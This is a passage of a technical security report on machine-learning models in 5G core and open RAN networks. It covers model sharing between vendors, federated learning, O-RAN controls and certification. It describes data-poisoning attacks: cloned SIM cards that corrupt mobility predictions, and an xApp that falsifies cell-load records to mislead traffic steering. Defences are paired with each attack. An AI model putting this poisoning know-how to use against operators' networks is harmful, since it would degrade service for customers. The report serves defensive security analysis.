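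Each participant gives the NRF a list of the vendors whose servers it will work with for each type of analytics. Suppose a participant from vendor B accepts vendor A for predicting device movements but not for analysing abnormal behaviour. Vendor A's server can get a token to include the participant in a project on device movements, but the NRF refuses it a token for a project on abnormal behaviour. The participant also checks the token when the server contacts it.

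The check on whether a participant may join is much weaker. The 2023 study listed authorisation to join as a potential requirement, but under the final rules, the server authorises a participant simply by selecting it. An authorised participant can still send a poisoned update, because the procedure has no step that examines the updates.

The January 2026 specification also covers vertical federated learning, in which participants hold different information about the same customers. For example, the operator knows how strong a phone's signal was, and a video company knows how often playback stopped. A company outside the network takes part through an exposure function, a gateway that applies the operator's access rules and can replace internal subscriber identifiers with external ones. These rules control who takes part and protect messages in transit, but they don't limit what the video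 company can infer from the results it legitimately receives.

### Sharing one model between vendors

Suppose vendor A's training function has produced a model of abnormal behaviour, vendor B's inference function needs it, and vendor C supplies the repository. The procedure works as follows:

1. A's training function gives the NRF a list of permitted vendors for each type of analytics. The list for abnormal behaviour contains A and B, and the list for device movements contains only A. B's inference function registers its vendor identity.
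2. The training function encrypts the model and stores it in the repository. It can include a list of the functions that may retrieve the model. Without a list, only the training function itself can retrieve it.
3. The inference function finds the training function through the NRF and requests a token for models of abnormal behaviour. The NRF sees that B is on the list for this type and issues the token.
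4. The inference function presents the token to the training function, which checks it and adds the inference function to the model's list in the repository. The repository accepts such a change only from the training function that stored the model.
5. The training function replies with the identities of the model and the repository.
6. The inference function gets another token, this time for the repository.
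7. The repository checks the token and the model's list, then returns the address of the file. The inference function downloads the model and decrypts it.

According to the 2023 study, one token isn't enough because an ordinary token covers a whole service, such as "retrieve models", and doesn't specify which models a function may retrieve. The list for each model provides that information. Encryption protects the models if somebody breaks into the repository, which the study says "cannot be considered as a fully trusted entity". A model can stay unencrypted only if the training function and the repository belong to the same system, vendor and operator security domain.

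The table shows how the rules apply to four requests.

| Request | Result |
|---|---|
| B's inference function asks for the model of abnormal behaviour | It gets the model |
| B's inference function asks for the model of device movements | The NRF refuses the token because B isn't on that list |
| A function has a token for the repository but never contacted the training function | The repository refuses because the function isn't on the model's list |
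| B's training function, which shares its own models of abnormal behaviour with vendor D, asks for A's | The NRF refuses because D could then get A's model through B |

The check in the last row was still undecided in the 2023 draft. A training function can now also fetch a model for another function. When it does, the NRF checks both vendors and authenticates both functions.

Unlike the draft, the 2026 text also lets the training function send the file's address directly in step 5, even if the file is in the repository. The inference function then skips the second token, and the repository doesn't check its list. 3GPP leaves the method of download to implementers, so unless the operator protects the download, anyone who learns the address may be able to fetch the file. One proposal in the 2023 study used addresses that work only once, which would limit the damage from a leak.

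### What the rules leave open

Both the 2023 draft and the January 2026 text leave the encryption method to vendors and do not specify how they should distribute the keys. Two vendors can follow the standard and still be unable to exchange a model, because they have to agree on a method and a key themselves. They could also agree on an insecure arrangement, such as storing the key in the repository beside the model.

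A better arrangement would be to encrypt each model with a new key, then encrypt that key separately with the public key of each permitted inference function. An intruder in the repository could not read the models. To admit another function, the training function would only have to encrypt the small key again with that function's public key.

The vendor lists are reliable only if each function is registered under its true vendor. The training function can't verify a vendor's identity and relies on the NRF to do so. If an intruder registers a function under vendor B's name, the NRF will treat it as one of B's products. The operator should therefore set the vendor identity itself when it installs a function, rather than accept the one the function reports.

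Removing a vendor from a list of permitted vendors may not take effect at once. Under the 2023 draft, the token rules don't apply to notifications, which training functions use to announce retrained models. A removed vendor could keep receiving them under an old subscription, so the operator should also cancel the vendor's subscriptions.

The model-sharing procedure also doesn't require a digest or signature for the model file. A compromised repository could return last year's encrypted model instead of the current one, and the inference function would decrypt it without an error. The signed manifests and version checks that protect the backbone model would prevent this, but the vendors would have to add them.

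Tokens and vendor lists, like signatures, are no evidence that the training data was clean. If somebody poisoned the data used to train A's model of abnormal behaviour, the procedure would still deliver the poisoned model to each vendor authorised to receive it. A model that one vendor trains and several others use can spread the damage further than the backbone detector could.

### Releases 19 and 20 and the 6G studies

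Release 19, the set of specifications that includes the January 2026 text, extends the same approach to more uses, including vertical federated learning and positioning. In positioning, a location function uses a model to work out where a phone is. The location function gets the model under the sharing rules above. Where consent rules apply, the operator needs the customer's consent to train the model on their data, but the customer's ordinary location privacy settings are enough when the finished model locates their phone.

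3GPP also works on networks that carry machine learning for third-party applications, as *AI/ML in 3GPP 5G Advanced* (2025) explains. Release 19 has a separate specification for this, ETSI's *Functional architecture and information flows for AIML Enablement Service* (2026). 3GPP's *TR 33.786* (2025) is a draft study of how to authorise members of federated learning groups and access to models in that service.

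Work on Release 20 and 6G is at an earlier stage, and 3GPP's study of 6G security, *TR 33.801-01* (2026), was still a draft in February 2026. Its first key issue concerns security domains and trust anchors, the starting points from which one system decides to trust another. Similarly, the 5G rules leave each operator and its vendors to decide how far the training function, the repository and the inference function trust one another.

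### A tested attack on movement predictions

Published attacks on NWDAF models are rare, partly because researchers have had few realistic systems to attack. *Enhanced Open-Source NWDAF for Event-Driven Analytics in 5G Networks* (2026) describes an NWDAF that ran its analytics on MNIST's handwritten digits, and leaves the use of live network data to future work.

In *Attacks Against Mobility Prediction in 5G Networks* (2024), Al Atiiq, Yuan and colleagues attacked a model that predicts which base station a device will use next and how long it will stay there. A core network can use such predictions to prepare resources before the device arrives. The team, from Lund University and Ericsson, had no access to real customers' movements, so it simulated them on a map of an Indian operator's base stations. The simulation included 10,000 office workers, 10,000 people who moved at random, like taxi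 drivers, and 10,000 who wandered around a small area, like street vendors. The team trained the models on four days of movements and tested them on the fifth.

The attacker in the study has cloned SIM cards so that two devices share one identity. The devices sit near different base stations and take turns connecting, so the network records one customer repeatedly moving between them, although nobody has moved. With 100 such devices, the accuracy of the office workers' model fell from 75% to 40%.

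Predictions for real customers were as accurate as before. The average accuracy fell only because it now included the attacker's unpredictable jumps. The danger is that the operator mistakes the drop for a change in customers' habits and retrains the model on data that includes the jumps. Al Atiiq and colleagues expect this retraining to make the model worse, which would be the most harmful step of the attack, but they didn't test it.

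The attack depends on producing many records. In the data that the team used to test a defence, 200 cloned devices produced 142,560 records, while 10,000 office workers produced 110,811. Each pair of cloned devices shares an identity, so the attacker has about 1,400 records per identity, compared with about 11 for an office worker. Limiting each customer's share of the training data, as with the limit for the backbone, would remove most of the jumps before retraining.

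The team's own defence was k-means clustering, which groups similar records. It separated the attacker's records from the real ones because the cloned devices always stayed connected for the same length of time. An attacker could vary the length, but longer stays would produce fewer records and weaken the attack. The operator could also check whether each movement is physically possible. A device that appears at two base stations 30 kilometres apart within a minute would have to travel at 1,800 kilometres an hour or more. An attacker could pass this check by choosing base stations close together, but would still exceed the limit on records per customer.

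## Machine learning in open radio access networks

In an open radio access network, applications from different vendors share a database and send commands to the same base stations, so one vendor's application can affect another vendor's model without requesting a copy of it. This differs from the 5G core, where vendors' products exchange models through a directory that checks each request.

The radio access network connects phones to the core network and consists mainly of base stations. Operators used to buy each base station as a closed product from a single vendor. The O-RAN ALLIANCE, an industry group founded in 2018, publishes specifications for the links between the parts, so operators can combine parts from several vendors.

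### The parts of an open network

An open base station has three units. The radio unit transmits and receives signals. The distributed unit schedules which phone uses which part of the spectrum, and the central unit manages connections and encrypts users' traffic. The distributed and central units can run as software on ordinary servers.

Two RAN Intelligent Controllers (RICs) adjust how these units behave. *Implementing and Evaluating Security in O-RAN* (Groen, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) explains that the near-real-time RIC makes decisions on a scale of 10 milliseconds to one second, and the non-real-time RIC makes slower ones. Operators can install other companies' applications on both, called xApps on the near-real-time RIC and rApps on the non-real-time RIC.

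| Link | What it connects | What it carries |
|---|---|---|
| E2 | Near-real-time RIC and base stations | Measurements in one direction, commands in the other |
| O1 | Management system and base stations | Performance data and settings |
| A1 | The two RICs | Policies |
| R1 | rApps and the non-real-time RIC | Data and machine-learning services |

xApps share measurements through a database in the near-real-time RIC. An xApp can also use another's predictions, or send commands that conflict with another's. For example, an energy-saving application might switch off a cell (the area that one set of antennas covers) just as a second application moves phones into it. The near-real-time RIC has a function that can advise an xApp about such conflicts before it acts. For rApps, work on conflicts is more recent, and the alliance published its first report on the subject in 2026.

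### One steering decision

Traffic steering means moving phones between cells to spread the load and give each customer a good connection. Dayaratne, Vo and colleagues (2024), in *Exploiting and Securing ML Solutions in Near-RT RIC*, describe a version with one rApp and five xApps:

1. The base stations report their performance over O1, including the load on each cell and the service each phone receives.
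2. The steering rApp collects these reports and trains a model on them in the non-real-time RIC, which is the training host.
3. The rApp uses the model and the operator's service agreements to produce policies, such as which cells certain phones should prefer. It sends the policies over A1.
4. A monitoring xApp collects fresh measurements over E2 and stores them in the shared database.
5. A quality xApp reads these measurements and predicts the speed a phone would get from its current cell and from each neighbouring one.
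6. An anomaly xApp looks for phones that behave strangely and reports them to the steering xApp.
7. The steering xApp feeds the policies, measurements, predictions and reports into a model of its own, which chooses a cell.
8. A control xApp sends the command over E2, and the phone moves.

Six different suppliers could have written these applications. The operator could check each one separately and still not know how they behave together.

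### What a legitimate application can change

Suppose the operator also installs an energy-saving xApp from a seventh supplier and lets it write to the database. A phone is getting 12 megabits per second from cell A. Cell B is 90% full and would give it 4. The energy-saving xApp changes B's recorded load to 30%, so the quality xApp predicts 20 megabits per second from B, and the steering xApp moves the phone there. The customer's connection drops to a third of its former speed, even though none of the six steering applications has malfunctioned and all their signatures are valid.

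The damage can outlast the false entry. If the operator later trains the quality model on the database's history, the records will pair a load of 30% with a speed of 4 megabits per second. The new model may learn that lightly loaded cells are slow and steer phones away from cells with spare capacity.

Here the attacker falsifies the record, whereas on the backbone the routers accurately record real traffic that the attacker sends. The operator can therefore look for contradictions. O1 and E2 carry measurements by separate routes, and cell B's average load over an hour should be about the same in both. A large difference would suggest that someone had altered the database. The check fails if the phones supply the false values, because both routes then carry them. Groen and colleagues give the example of a phone that reports a low speed while receiving a high one.

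*O-RAN Security Threat Modeling and Risk Assessment* (O-RAN ALLIANCE, 2025) describes how an attacker who controls one data source can poison a model while knowing only its inputs and outputs. An attacker who also knows the algorithm and its thresholds can poison the model slowly, which the alliance considers very hard to detect. A manipulated model could favour some subscribers over others without causing an outage.

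### What researchers have examined

Dayaratne and colleagues chose a malicious xApp as their attacker because it costs far less than a radio jammer or a fake base station. They assumed it could read and write the shared database and send commands over E2. The assumption was reasonable at the time because the alliance's own security group had reported that the databases lacked authentication or authorisation.

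Besides poisoning, the study describes how such an xApp could carry out membership inference, either by searching the database for leftover training records or by changing one customer's data and watching how the steering responds. It could gather enough information to imitate the model in similar ways. It could also stop the steering without attacking a model, by flooding the messaging system between xApps. The study analyses these attacks but does not measure them, so it does not estimate how many customers would lose service or how much speed they would lose.

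Groen and colleagues were concerned that an attacker on E2, the link between a base station and the near-real-time RIC, could insert false measurements or commands. They added IPsec, a standard way of encrypting network links, to E2 and compared delay and capacity with and without it.

Encryption added at least 57 bytes to each packet but no more than 50 microseconds of processing delay, which is 0.5% of the shortest control loop. The processor was a tighter limit, holding throughput to about 505 megabits per second with the slowest encryption method and 1,370 with the fastest, AES-GCM. Key length made almost no difference.

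E2 traffic averaged 3.5 megabits per second with ten phones. If it grew in proportion to the number of phones, the slowest method would reach its limit at about 1,400 phones and the fastest at about 3,900. The real limits depend on the hardware, and a newer desktop processor was about 3.5 times as fast in a separate benchmark. An operator can also reduce the traffic by requesting fewer reports. Sending them every 333 milliseconds instead of every 250 cut it by a quarter, though the steering would then use slightly older data.

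Encryption does not help with the energy-saving xApp, which reads the data after decryption. To counter attacks on the model, Groen's team tried autoencoders, because compressing and rebuilding an input can remove small, unnatural changes before the input reaches the model. The team tested them on an xApp that used deep reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error with a neural network) and found that conventional autoencoders gave "a good degree of protection" against adversarial inputs. I doubt that an autoencoder would do as much against the false load of 30%, because that is an ordinary value and only the other measurements could show that it is wrong.

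### The mandatory controls

Both studies predate the O-RAN ALLIANCE's current mandatory requirements, which the alliance listed in a security update of 24 February 2026. Vendors must sign their applications, and the management system must validate the signatures. Every software delivery must include a vendor-signed bill of materials in the format of the NTIA, a US government agency. Other requirements cover security logs, certificates, least privilege and the secure removal of old applications.

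The category for AI and machine learning has 14 entries. Some cover the integrity and confidentiality of models and who may use them. Others are techniques, including adversarial training, differential privacy, distillation and combining several models. A few are closer to goals, such as "data poisoning prevention" and "robust AI/ML models".

An operator may not be able to apply all the defenses on the alliance's list at once. In Landseer's tests on an image classifier, adversarial training conflicted with differential privacy, and the list includes both.

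The update gives only a short phrase for each entry and refers readers to the full specification for details. The table suggests how an operator could test six of the entries and what would remain uncertain if each test passed.

| Control | Possible test | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Signing and validation of applications | Change one byte of a signed package and try to install it | Whether the genuine application writes false data |
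| Signed bill of materials | Check the signature and compare the list with the files delivered | What data the supplier trained its model on |
| Model integrity and authorisation | Change one weight and try to load the model; request the model from an unauthorised application | Whether the original weights contain a backdoor |
| Data sanitisation | Submit an impossible value, such as a cell load of 140% | Whether plausible values are true |
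| Poisoning prevention | Add a set number of false records, retrain the model and measure the loss of accuracy | How the model would respond to a different attack |
| Retraining | Measure the time needed to train and release a replacement | Whether the new training data is clean |

The first three tests have a clear right answer, but the fourth has one only for values that are obviously impossible. The result for poisoning prevention depends on the tester's choice of attack and pass mark, as with ETSI's requirement to withstand adversarial attacks.

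### How precise the specification is

ETSI's *O-RAN Security Requirements and Controls Specifications* (2025) reproduces version 9.1 of the alliance's rules. Many of its requirements for the RICs are precise. The near-real-time RIC must authenticate any xApp that registers to use the database. xApps and the RIC's own services must authenticate each other, and only authorised xApps may send commands to base stations. A tester can attempt each forbidden action and see whether it fails.

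Other requirements are more open to interpretation. Both RICs must recover "without catastrophic failure" from a flood of traffic, but the requirement doesn't specify the size of the flood or the time allowed for recovery. The near-real-time RIC must detect and resist "content-related attacks" over several links. The examples given are injection and buffer overflow attacks, which exploit software faults, whereas a false load of 30% doesn't require one.

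Many of the technical controls also use the words "shall support". A product can meet such a requirement by including a feature, even if the operator never switches it on, so the operator has to test its own network as well as the vendor's product.

The database rules would keep out an unregistered xApp, which closes part of the gap that Dayaratne and colleagues used. They offer less protection against the energy-saving xApp, which is registered and has permission to write. The RIC must authorise access to the database, but the requirement doesn't specify whether permission applies to the whole database or to single fields. Least privilege is included in the text on xApps' permissions only "as a guideline". An operator can go further by letting only the monitoring xApp write cell measurements and limiting the energy-saving xApp to writing its own results. The monitoring xApp could still falsify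 its measurements, so the comparison with O1 would remain useful.

The version that ETSI published in June 2025 has no section on AI and machine learning. The alliance has since updated its own text. O-RAN ALLIANCE's *71 New or Updated O-RAN Technical Documents Released since November 2025* (2026) reports that version 14 added checks on a model's dependencies, continuous security monitoring for AI, stricter least-privilege rules, and expiry dates for authorisations. Version 15 was released by July and added rules on unauthorised software and on failed updates and rollbacks.

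A contract that asks only for "the O-RAN security specification" is ambiguous, because a supplier could deliver a product that meets version 9.1 but has none of the AI controls. The operator should name the version and decide how to handle later ones, since the alliance updated its main security documents three times in 2024 (O-RAN ALLIANCE, 2025).

Tests of the AI controls may take longer to appear. The alliance updated its security test specification twice in 2026, and its summaries of those updates mention passwords, certificates, encryption on the link to the radio unit, malformed messages and permissions, but no tests of the AI controls. A separate specification for R1 includes tests of model training, deployment and discovery. Those tests check whether products conform and work together, so a training service could pass them even if its data were poisoned.

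### Gaps and certification

The alliance measures its specifications against zero trust, the principle that no device or account should be trusted merely because of its place in the network. In February 2026 it named five areas that still needed more specification:

- backup
- policies for dividing the network into segments, and monitoring of those segments
- protection of the supply chain
- the data that operators need for their inventories of assets
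- protection of the software layer that connects applications to hardware accelerators

Four of these would affect recovery from the energy-saving xApp's false entries. The operator needs a backup of the database from before the tampering, an inventory to find every model that used the altered records, and segmentation to limit what else the xApp could reach. Supply-chain rules might have kept the xApp out.

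By July, the O-RAN ALLIANCE considered that its specifications had reached "Initial", the second of four levels on the zero-trust scale of the American cybersecurity agency CISA. *59 New or Updated O-RAN Technical Documents Released since March 2026* (2026) dates this to the March release and reports that the alliance had finished resolving the gaps for that level, but it does not cover the five areas individually. The alliance also replaced the label "Out of Scope for O-RAN" with "Not Applicable for O-RAN ALLIANCE Specifications", though operators may still have to deal with items that carry that label. The level describes the specifications, and a network that applies them badly could be much less secure.

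Security certification has only just begun. Operators asked for it in a poll in early 2025, and the alliance set up an assurance programme with the GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association, which already runs a security scheme for network equipment. The alliance postponed adding the programme to its certification procedures from the February 2026 release to the March release. The documents it announced in July define the first security certificate, which covers radio units.

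Radio units don't run xApps or rApps. The alliance's plans for 2026 also include assurance specifications for the distributed unit and the management system. The non-real-time RIC is part of the management system, so that specification might cover some of the steering rApp's environment. The plans don't include the near-real-time RIC, where the energy-saving xApp altered the database. For now, an operator that wants independent evidence about its xApps has to commission the tests itself.

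### Does openness make the network less secure?

Critics of open networks argue that every new link, supplier and application gives an attacker another way in. Liang and Zhang (2026) credit the open design with better interoperability and lower costs, but warn that it brings critical security and privacy problems. The alliance largely agrees about the exposure, acknowledging in its threat model that the attack surface "expands considerably" compared with a conventional radio network, partly because of the new links and the support for machine learning.

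Supporters often reply that most of the threats are not new. They usually say that about 4% are unique to open networks, a figure from the *Open RAN Security Report* (2023). For that report, the Critical and Emerging Technology Working Group of the Quad (Australia, India, Japan and the United States) applied STRIDE to the O-RAN specifications and compared the results with conventional networks. The cloud platform had the most threats, but the group attributed these to running network software on shared servers, which closed networks can also do.

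The 4% figure is a share of the threats on a list, so a trivial threat counts as much as one that could shut down a city's network. It also leaves out threats that open networks share with other modern designs. An operator that replaces old single-vendor base stations with an open network on cloud servers also becomes exposed to cloud threats that the 4% doesn't include.

The list has also changed since 2023. Threats to machine learning take up about a page in ETSI's *O-RAN Security Threat Modeling and Risk Assessment* (2025), which reproduces version 3 of the alliance's threat model. Version 5 lists more than two dozen such threats over about nine pages. Some of these also apply to closed networks, so the share unique to open networks could have risen or fallen.

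The Quad's working group concluded that an open network can be as secure as a conventional one if the operator applies the recommended measures. Its laboratory tests support this only in part, because they covered only the link between the radio and distributed units. The group inferred from the results that other links would benefit from the same kinds of control. It left the poisoning of AI models as an open challenge.

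The better argument for openness is that operators can inspect an open network and replace parts of it. The working group lists openly specified, verifiable security controls among the advantages. An operator can compare measurements from O1 with those in the shared database, as in the example of cell B, without the supplier's permission, whereas a closed base station may offer no way to compare the measurements inside it with those that leave it.

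Even with an open link, the supplier of the quality xApp can follow every specification and still keep its code, weights and training data secret. The operator can then see only the model's inputs and outputs, which may be enough to notice bad predictions but probably won't reveal a backdoor.

If the quality xApp's predictions go wrong, the operator can replace it with a competitor's product in the same network, which is much harder with a closed base station. But if the operator trains the new model on the same database, that model will learn from the same false records.
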